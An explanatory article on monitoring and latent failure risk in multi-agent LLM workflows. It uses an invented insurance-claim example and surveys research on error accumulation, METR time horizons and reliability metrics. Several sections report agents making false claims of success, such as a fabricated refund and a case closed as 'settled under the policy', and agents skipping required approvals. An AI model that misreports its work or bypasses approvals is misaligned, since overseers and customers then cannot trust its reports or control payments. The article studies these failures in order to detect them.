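# Monitoring and latent failure risk in multi-agent systems with many tool calls

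## Agents, tool calls and failures that stay hidden

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work together on one job. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops. Most of the actions that matter are tool calls, each made up of a structured request to outside software, such as a database query or a payment, and the result that comes back. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) studies reliability through tool calls because agents affect the outside world mainly through them.

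A workflow is the whole job, from the first instruction to the final result, and a run is one execution of it. A handoff occurs when one agent passes instructions, results or evidence to another. A trace records a run's messages, tool calls, results, times and costs in order. A run can contain dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and a mistake near the start can stay hidden for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong. Monitoring aims to find such mistakes while they are still hidden, or at least before they do much damage.

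Designers usually arrange the agents in one of a few ways. In a sequence, each agent passes its output to the next. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of a planner, a worker, a verifier and an agent that makes the final decision. Under a coordinator, helpers receive parts of the job and send back what they find. In the paper's version, a supervisor delegates to a worker, then checks the evidence and decides. In a flat group, the agents exchange messages without routing everything through one of them. The paper's flat design keeps the sequence and only adds a branch that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

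The arrangement of agents determines how many routes a piece of information can take. In a pure sequence, whatever an agent leaves out is lost to every later agent, unless one of them goes back to the source. While older distributed software mostly exchanges structured messages, using protocols with explicit ways to detect lost or damaged messages, agents often write to each other in ordinary language. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a message can arrive on time and read well but still lack something the next agent needs.

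### An invented insurance claim

In this invented case, an insurer handles household claims with four agents in sequence, and one claim takes 60 tool calls. An intake agent reads the claim and fetches the policy (calls 1 to 9). A coverage agent decides whether the policy covers the loss (10 to 27), an assessment agent works out the amount (28 to 47), and a payment agent pays and closes the case (48 to 60).

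A customer claims €8,400 for a basement that a river flooded. The policy excludes floods. Call 8 fetches the complete policy from the insurer's database. At call 9, the intake agent writes the policy into a shared case file for the coverage agent but leaves out the exclusions field. The call returns normally because the case file's format makes that field optional. The coverage agent finds no exclusion that applies and records the loss as covered. The assessment agent checks the repair invoices, which are genuine, and adds them up correctly. At call 58, the payment agent sends €8,400. Call 59 sends the customer a letter, and call 60 closes the case as "settled under the policy".

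Every call has returned normally. The wrong payment goes out 49 calls after the fault. The detection delay, which is the number of calls or the time between a fault and its discovery, is longer because nobody has discovered the fault by call 60. An auditor might find it weeks later. Zhou and colleagues recorded a similar run in their tests. They removed three required evidence fields from a worker's message, the verifier accepted what was left, and the run failed without any recorded alarm.

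### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms that engineers still use to describe failures and their causes. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is dormant until some input or condition activates it and it produces an error. An error that no message or signal has revealed is latent.

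Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes a chain in which activation leads from fault to error, propagation from error to failure, and causation from one failure to the next fault. The difficulty with groups of agents comes from causation. If component A delivers something wrong to component B, A has failed, but for B the same event is an external fault, which then causes an error in B's own state.

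In the insurance claim, the omission at call 9 is the fault. It puts an error into the case file, and the error is latent because nothing signals it. The coverage agent reads the incomplete policy and makes a wrong decision, which is a failure of that agent and an external fault for the assessment agent. The error stays inside the insurer's system until call 58, when it reaches the outside world and the workflow fails.

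The omission also depended on an older defect, a case file that accepts a policy without exclusions. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of internal fault a vulnerability, meaning that it does no harm until an external fault exploits it. Whether an investigator calls the omission or the file format "the" fault therefore depends on where they draw the system's boundary. The word "adjudged" in the definition seems to allow for this judgment.

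Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may not become a failure. First, redundancy in the system, intended or accidental, may stop it. For instance, the coverage agent might have fetched the original policy again. Second, the system may never use the faulty part of the state. If a burst pipe had flooded the basement, the flood exclusion would have been irrelevant, and the same omission at call 9 would have ended in a correct payment. A correct result is therefore weak evidence that a run contained no faults, and a workflow can carry the same defect through hundreds of claims before it causes a failure.

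For agents, it is convenient to use the looser term "latent fault" for a fault that is already present in a run or a design but has not yet produced a visible failure. The term covers both dormant faults and undetected errors, which someone watching a run from outside can seldom tell apart.

### Latent failures in organisations

The word "latent" was also used in earlier research on industrial accidents. The psychologist James Reason examined disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and distinguished two kinds of human failure in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, generally made by front-line staff such as pilots and control room operators. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for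 a long time until a local event triggers it. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to cause them.

Reason drew partly on a nuclear industry analysis of 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes, and by his reading operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest lay in maintenance or in earlier decisions by the organisation. On these figures, an investigation that examines only the last person to touch the controls would usually miss earlier causes.

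Ten years later Reason (2000), in *Human error*, preferred the term "latent conditions" and described a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice open and close, and an accident usually happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up. He argued that the exact form of the next active failure is often hard to foresee, but people can find and repair latent conditions before an accident. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues sort the theory into four levels, from lowest to highest: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, supervisory factors and organisational influences.

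This applies directly to the design of an agent workflow. People at the insurer chose to make the exclusions field optional, to have no one compare the coverage decision with the original policy, and to set the payment limit high enough for €8,400 to go out without review. These are latent conditions in Reason's sense because people created them away from the work itself, long before this customer's basement flooded.

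Reason's categories fit the fault inside the run less well. A front-line agent left out the exclusions, which resembles an active failure, but the omission had no immediate effect, which resembles a latent one. Such a fault also stays hidden for minutes or hours rather than years. Reason made his categories for organisations in which the people who act are different from the people who design. That division is less clear in a chain of agents because the agents pass on their own output so quickly.

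The systems also differ in their defences. The disasters that Reason studied happened in heavily protected plants and vehicles, where an accident required several causes to coincide. He expected accidents in simpler systems to need fewer latent failures, because those systems have fewer defences. The invented insurer is closer to these simpler systems. One omission and one permissive file format were enough to cause its failure, because there was no other defence to stop it.

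In 1990 Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" in the body, but added that the metaphor was "far from being a workable theory". He thought it would have little value if investigators could recognise latent failures only after an accident. In his view, it needed a set of general indicators that could be checked beforehand, and a demonstrated connection between those indicators and accidents. Anyone who proposes to monitor agents needs to provide both as well.

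### How a run can end

A crash is the easiest failure to handle, because the run stops and something reports an error. A failure that the agent admits is nearly as easy, because a person or another program can take over. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) argues that how a deployed agent fails matters as much as whether it fails.

A silent failure raises no error, crash or alarm. Kaynar and colleagues trace many of these failures to what they call silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact and builds on it. In one of their tests, a file read returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added up those rows and reported 32,000 dollars as the total revenue "across all rows", but the correct total was 48,750 dollars. A refusal of access rarely leads to this kind of failure, because an agent is unlikely to mistake a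 permission error for data. Half a table, however, can look complete, and a policy returned without its exclusions can look like a policy that has none.

Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" only for a system that delivers no output at all. They call a failure that occurs without a warning an "unsignaled failure", which is closer to what current research on agents means by "silent failure".

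False success is a silent failure in which the agent also reports that the task is done when the system's state shows it is not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database has no record of either. False successes made up from 3% to about 76% of all failures across the settings he studied. The insurance claim is a slightly different example. The payment did go out, but the description of it in the closing note, as a claim the insurer settled "under the policy", is false and contradicted by the insurer's own policy database.

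The last case is a run that reaches the right result by breaking the rules, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". The paper proposes judging a run by its cost, the quality of its interaction with the user and its compliance with the rules, as well as by its result. According to Advani, the study found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that one customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. Corrupt success and false success need different checks, because a program that compares the final state of a database with the correct state would catch a false success but miss a corrupt one.

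| Ending | How it would look in a household claim | Signal at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The payment service returns an error and the run stops | An error message |
| Honest failure | The coverage agent reports that the exclusions are missing and stops | The agent's own report |
| Silent failure | The insurer pays for an excluded flood, and every call returns normally | None |
| False success | The same payment goes out, and the agent closes the case as "settled under the policy" | None, apart from a misleading report of success |
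| Corrupt success | A customer with a valid claim gets the right amount, but the payment agent skips a required second approval | None, and the final result is correct |

### What the insurer's records would show

Suppose the insurer keeps three records of its system. One is an uptime dashboard, which shows whether each service responds and how quickly. On the day of the payment, it would show that the four agents, the database and the payment service were working and that all 60 calls had succeeded. This would be accurate, but it would not show whether the customer was entitled to the money.

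The error log would contain nothing about this claim, because software adds an entry when a call raises an exception or returns an error code, and no call did either. Error logs do catch many failures. When Iannillo and colleagues classified incident reports from public repositories of agent tools, explicit errors made up 71% of the mix from which they built their tests, and silently wrong content made up 19%. But the reports come from people who had noticed a problem, so the true share of silent faults may well be higher.

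A full trace records much more. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation's name, start and end times, status and other details. Every span except the topmost identifies a parent, so the spans form a tree. The run is the root, each agent's work is a child of the run, and each tool call is a child of the agent that made it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a common format from an open-source project, defines span types for a workflow, an agent and a tool, but the document still has the status "Development". Honeycomb, which sells software for inspecting traces, says the fields of such a span include the agent's name, the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the parameters sent and the result returned.

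In the trace of the claim, calls 8 and 9 would appear next to each other under the intake agent. The result of call 8 includes the flood exclusion, which call 9 omits from its parameters. Anyone who compared the two would have found the fault 49 calls before the payment. But a reader of the trace would have no obvious reason to compare them, because call 9 has a normal status like the other 59 calls and its fault is missing information.

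The trace may not contain the evidence. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software record the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, but makes it optional to record the content of messages, including tool calls and their results. If the insurer's engineers had left content recording off, which is itself a latent condition, their trace could show that call 9 took place, how long it took and how much text the model handled, but not the content that mattered.

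Evidence about such faults and what catches them comes from mathematical models, repeated trials, tests with deliberately injected faults, studies of automatic detectors, annotated traces, incident reports and field studies, and legal and organisational documents. Each kind of evidence has its own limitations. For example, researchers know exactly where an injected fault is, but the fault is artificial. Incident reports describe real damage but seldom include the number of runs that went well.

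## How errors accumulate over a long chain of calls

The simplest model of a long run assumes that every call has the same probability p of being correct, that calls fail independently, and that a single bad call spoils the result. A run of n calls then succeeds with probability p^n. The invented insurance claim takes 60 calls, so its run succeeds about 55% of the time if each call is 99% reliable, and about 94% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable. For 99% of such runs to succeed, no more than about one call in 6,000 could fail.

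Most workflows succeed more often than this, because agents and checks repair some of the faults. If q is the fault rate per call and r is the share of faults that they correct in time, the success rate becomes (1 − q(1 − r))^n. With a fault rate of 1% and repair of 80%, a run of 60 calls succeeds about 89% of the time. Repairing four faults in five has the same effect as cutting the fault rate per call to a fifth. An insurer that rents its language model from another company has little influence over q, but it can do a good deal to raise r.

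### How long a fault stays hidden

Repairing a fault helps only if it happens before the fault causes damage. Suppose each later call exposes a latent fault with probability c, for instance because the call needs a missing field. The mean detection delay is then 1/c calls, and the chance that the fault is still hidden after k calls is (1 − c)^k. At c = 0.05, the mean delay is 20 calls, and about 8% of faults are still hidden after 50.

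In the insurance claim, 48 calls lie between the omission at call 9 and the payment at call 58. With c = 0.05, the insurer would have had a 91% chance of discovering the omission before it paid. If the omission had happened at call 50, only seven calls would have remained before the payment, and the chance would have been 30%. In this model, later faults are more likely to go undiscovered before the payment, which is a reason to put a check directly before it, whatever else the insurer checks earlier.

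The model's weak point is its assumption that c is the same for every fault. If half of all faults had a 10% chance of exposure per call and the other half had none, the average would still be 5%, but about half of the faults would still be hidden after 50 calls, instead of 8%. The omission at call 9 is one of the faults that never surface, since no later call fetched the original policy. Engineers who estimate c from the faults they have found will also tend to overestimate it, because faults with a c near zero are missing from their sample.

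### The half-life model and METR's time horizons

Most of the data on how success declines with task length comes from single agents. METR, a research group, tests models on software tasks of different lengths and reports the results as time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its success against the logarithm of human time.

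Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler account of these data, in which an agent has a roughly constant hazard rate. This means that its chance of failing in the next minute of human task time is the same however far it has come. This is the independent-error model with minutes in place of calls. The success rate halves with every half-life, so an agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord reasoned that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

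The model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, fits the half-life model much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's time horizons for it on the original set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. Under the constant hazard that the half-life model assumes, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the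 half-life model predicts a factor of about three.

A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce such a ratio even if each task had a constant hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the other 70% are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Short tasks fail mainly because some are hard, so overall success drops to 80% at a task length of only 26 minutes. Most hard tasks already fail at that length, so success then declines more slowly and reaches 50% only at 4 hours 51 minutes. The ratio of the two lengths is again 0.09. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

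The ratio also depends on METR's curve, because both horizons come from the same fitted line. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that their ratio is 4^(−1/β), where β is the slope of that line. Opus 4.5's two horizons therefore provide a single measurement of the slope, with β at about 0.58. The half-life ratio would require a β of about 1.22.

Newer figures mostly support the same conclusion. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, so results from the original set are not directly comparable. In Zhao's analysis of the revised data, 19 of 20 models had a slope of at most 1, and therefore a ratio of at most 0.25. Results varied more on the original set, where Zhao's slope of 1.11 for GPT-5 corresponds to a ratio of 0.29, quite close to Ord's prediction. Zhao gives no margin of error for these slopes, and the margins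 on the horizons are wide. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The fitted value was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton inferred that people who get through the first few minutes of a task seldom fail later, while models keep a higher rate of random failure throughout. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

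METR's data do not seem to show whether an agent's hazard, its chance of failing at the next moment if it has not failed yet, stays constant or falls as it works. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's type with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curve could even come from tasks whose hazard rises as the agent works. The hazard may fall across a set of tasks only because agents fail the hard tasks early, which leaves the easier ones.

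Zhao addresses this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. When tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, and the strength of this agreement shows how much of the curve is due to the mix of difficulties. Under several assumptions that the data cannot verify, Zhao finds no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results are evidence against a constant or falling hazard and suggest that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. On the revised tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also offers a more mundane explanation, that difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a human needs.

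The answer would affect where an organisation puts its checks. If hazards really fall within a run, most checks should be on the early calls. If they rise, checks should become more frequent towards the end. If the decline comes from a mix of easy and hard cases, the insurer would do better to identify the hard claims and monitor them throughout.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Starting from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes of human work, while METR's curve, extended that far, gives about seven seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve generally gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's paper states that the data are insufficient to measure even the 95% horizon confidently. Published horizons are therefore not reliable enough for calculating how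 often a payment workflow will go wrong.

Another reason for caution is that none of METR's tasks involve other autonomous agents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's caveat to this effect, which adds that coordinating with other agents would probably make tasks harder. The tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

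### Faults that are not independent

Earlier errors can make later ones more likely, which the formulas above do not account for. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and plan needed for a long task, so that any mistakes would be in carrying it out. Models became more likely to err when their context, the text they work from, contained their own earlier errors. The length of the context did not fully explain this effect, and larger models showed it too. It weakened when models reasoned at length before answering.

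This "self-conditioning" does not change the basic p^n model, in which the first fault already ruins the run, but it makes repair less valuable. Suppose that checks repair 80% of faults, but that even corrected mistakes stay in the agent's context, and the fault rate rises from 1% to 3% after the first fault. The success rate over 60 calls would be about 85%, compared with 89% if the fault rate stayed at 1%. These rates are invented, but the difference suggests that a workflow should remove a mistake from the agent's context once a check has corrected it.

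*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report supported by the Australian government, describes six ways in which agents can fail as a group even when one organisation controls all of them. It starts from the premise that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In "cascading reliability failures", individual agents' erratic mistakes spread through the network and reinforce each other. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models have the same vulnerabilities and fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents support each other's errors and reach a false consensus.

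Shared weaknesses can make a second check nearly worthless. If two checkers each catch 80% of faults and miss different ones at random, together they catch 96%, and a 60-call run with a 1% fault rate per call succeeds about 98% of the time. If they run on the same model and miss exactly the same faults, the success rate stays at the 89% achieved with one checker. Real pairs will fall between these two cases. The Gradient Institute's report gives organisations a vocabulary and methods for finding out where, but it is guidance and does not assess how severe the failures would be. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that simply adding more agents will not help a team limited by shared failures.

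### Whether more agents multiply errors or correct them

The most widely cited measurements come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from three companies and six sets of tasks, from web research to software repair. It kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same so that differences in results would come from how the agents were arranged.

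In the independent design, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator cross-checks its helpers' work. In a decentralised team, agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team combines a coordinator with some direct exchange between agents.

The paper's "error amplification" factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones, attract the most attention. They are "trace-level" measures of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the text of the traces. The factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many failures, since the single agents already failed on 53% of tasks and no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average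 success rates give even lower values for three of the four designs, as the third column below shows.

| Design | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent (calculated) | Trace-level error amplification | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
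| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The trace-level measure has other problems. It is highest for the one design in which agents do not communicate, where Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures. It also did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if agents fail independently and any surviving error spoils the result, a team's failure rate is at most a single agent's rate multiplied by the number of agents. The main comparison used up to four agents, so a factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates under those assumptions either.

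Kim and colleagues' findings about particular errors are more useful for monitoring. One category is context omission, in which an agent fails to use information that came up earlier, much as the insurer's agents lost the flood exclusion. Its rate was 8.3% in centralised teams and 11.2% in decentralised ones, compared with 24.1% for independent agents and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Agents that check one another do seem to catch this kind of error.

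The checking takes extra turns, however, and each turn can introduce a fault. Under the independent-error model, a fault rate of 1% per turn would give a success rate of 93% for a single agent's 7.2 turns and 76% for a centralised team's 27.7 turns. On average, the two actually succeeded about equally often. Correction within the team may have made up for the additional turns, or many of those turns may have been harmless. Results also varied widely between tasks. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50% worse at planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. A claim that passes through intake, coverage, assessment and payment looks more like the planning tasks.

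There is only weak early evidence that using different models for different agents helps with monoculture. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while the decentralised teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. These overall scores do not show whether agents in the mixed teams shared fewer mistakes.

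*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) disputes the earlier finding that additional agents bring diminishing returns. It attributes the diminishing returns to designs that let agents read an unlimited amount of each other's output, and reports gains up to 128 agents with a shared store of messages in which no agent has to wait for another. This challenges the claim about team size more than the figures on error amplification.

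Whether an error grows or dies out in a group of agents depends on how fast it spreads and how fast the agents correct it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) finds that an error initially spreads if βρ > δ. Here β is the rate at which an error passes along a connection, δ is the rate at which agents correct it, and ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections, measures how densely the agents are connected. In a group of four agents that all read each other's messages, ρ is 3. If β is 0.1, then βρ is 0.3, so the error spreads when δ is 0.2 and dies out when δ is 0.35.

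In the paper's experiments, errors quickly reached most of the group when agents were densely connected or communicated through a hub, and spread more slowly in decentralised groups. This seems to contradict what Kim and colleagues found for centralised teams. The results could both be right, because a coordinator can stop an error if it checks its helpers' work, but will send the error to everyone at once if it only relays that work.

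In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the behaviour of each agent to try to predict how an error spreads through a workflow. They compare pairs of runs that are identical except for an inserted error, and measure how much each agent's input and output change. They then combine these responses along each route through the workflow. If one agent passes on 60% of an error and the next passes on half of what it receives, 30% arrives by that route. They add the contributions of parallel routes. Across six arrangements of agents, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly.

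The tests used question answering with models from one family, and the scores measure how far an error changes the final answer, not the probability that a task fails. But the method distinguishes an error that reaches one agent from an error that reaches all of them, such as the insurer's omission once it was in the shared case file.

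## Tests that repeat and vary the same task

A mix of easy and hard tasks makes both METR's time horizons and average success rates difficult to interpret. Suppose two agents each score 80% on a test of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success each time it tries any task. An insurer could use the first agent by finding out which kinds of claim it gets wrong and sending those to a person. This wouldn't work with the second agent, because it could later mishandle a claim that it settled correctly in testing.

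Running each task repeatedly distinguishes the two agents. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For the first agent, both equal 0.80 for every k. For the second, pass@8 is above 0.9999 but pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 0.17. Pass@k may be enough for a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that works, but an insurer needs pass^k because a payment takes effect the first time the agent makes it.

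The second measure comes from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual estimate from n runs with c successes as C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. The calculation assumes every run starts from the same conditions. If nobody resets the insurer's database between runs, the first run may have already paid the claim when the second starts.

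Real agents fall somewhere between the two invented ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test that repeated 87 tasks five times, in which 19.3% of individual runs succeeded. The agent passed all five runs on 12 tasks. It would have done so on almost none if every task had the same 19.3% chance of success, so the tasks clearly differed in difficulty. The agent solved 24 tasks at least once but failed at least one run on half of them. Average scores barely changed between the original runs and the repeats because improvements on some tasks offset declines on others.

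Even on easy tasks, an agent can solve far more problems at least once than it solves every time. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on planning and optimisation problems. On the 32 easiest, the agent's average success rate was 39.6%, but it solved 56.3% at least once and only 21.9% every time. On the 34 hardest, it solved 11 at least once and one every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap for GLM-5.3-Flash on one group of 48 tasks, with a pass@3 of 0.54 and a pass^3 of 0.31, but GPT-6 Astra had equal values for the two measures on another group of tasks in the same test.

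Many published scores show none of this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers often report only the average success rate, and too often base it on a single run.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) proposed a much fuller description of how an agent behaves. They defined twelve measures for four concerns taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

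| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by type of action | 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two runs have the same mix of actions and 1 if they share none |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | 1 minus the average edit distance between two runs' actions, divided by the length of the longer run |
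| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and field names |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
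| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

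An agent that always fails a task gets the same outcome consistency score on it as an agent that always succeeds. The first agent in the example above scores 1.0, because p is either 0 or 1 for every task. The second scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency still partly depends on it. If the second agent's chance of success rose from 80% to 95% on every task, its score would rise from 0.36 to 0.81.

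Testing each task only five times, as the Princeton group did, also inflates an inconsistent agent's score. The observed p varies by chance around the true one, and squaring makes this variation raise the average score. If the true consistency is C and each task has K runs, the expected score is C + (1 − C)/K. With five runs, the second agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and the coin-flipping agent would score 0.20 instead of 0. The first agent would still score 1.0, so the bias narrows the difference between consistent and inconsistent agents. Readers can correct a published score S for this bias by calculating (KS − 1)/(K − 1).

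The two trajectory measures compare the paths an agent takes in different runs. Suppose the coverage agent fetches the policy, reads the claim and records a decision in one run, but reads the claim before fetching the policy in another. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so they score 1 by type. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in three steps, so they score 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, by order. Whether this difference matters depends on the job. An auditor would prefer a fixed order, but an agent that can vary its route may cope better with obstacles.

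Fault robustness is an agent's success rate when some tool calls fail, divided by its normal success rate. An agent that normally solves 80% of tasks and solves 72% when some tool calls fail scores 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. A weak agent can therefore score as well as a strong one if faults reduce both success rates by the same proportion.

After each task, the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded. Tasks are then grouped by stated confidence, and calibration is calculated as 1 − Σ(n_b/N)|y_b − c_b|, where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, y_b is the group's success rate and c_b is its average confidence. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks failed. Discrimination measures how well a signal does that, using AUROC, the chance that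 the signal ranks a random successful run and a random failed run in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

To measure harm severity, a language model (the "LLM judge") reads each trace and looks for broken rules. Each violation has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how serious it is. If an agent breaks a rule in four of 100 tasks, three times mildly and once severely, its harm severity score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1)/4, or 0.56. The combined safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average weight, here 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or 0.98. That score looks reassuring even though the agent did serious harm once in 100 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters, but their safety score is also an average and can hide them too.

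### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that need web searches, files and code, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent ran every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the data formats or made some tool calls fail.

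Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Agents tended to take the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order.

Newer models, especially Anthropic's, had become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at recognising their own failures. On GAIA, their discrimination between successes and failures had stagnated or declined. On tau-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to improve their results by skipping tasks on which their confidence was low. An insurer could not rely on such an agent to flag the claims that a person should review.

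Models differed widely in how well they handled reworded tasks. The paraphrases imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but kept all the information. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, where few sequences of actions are valid and a slight misreading can do limited damage. On GAIA, several models did much worse, because a slightly different reading can start a completely different search. Rewording could matter more in a multi-agent system than in these tests, because an agent that takes its instructions from another agent will rarely see the same wording twice. Its sensitivity to phrasing may then look like ordinary variation between runs of the workflow.

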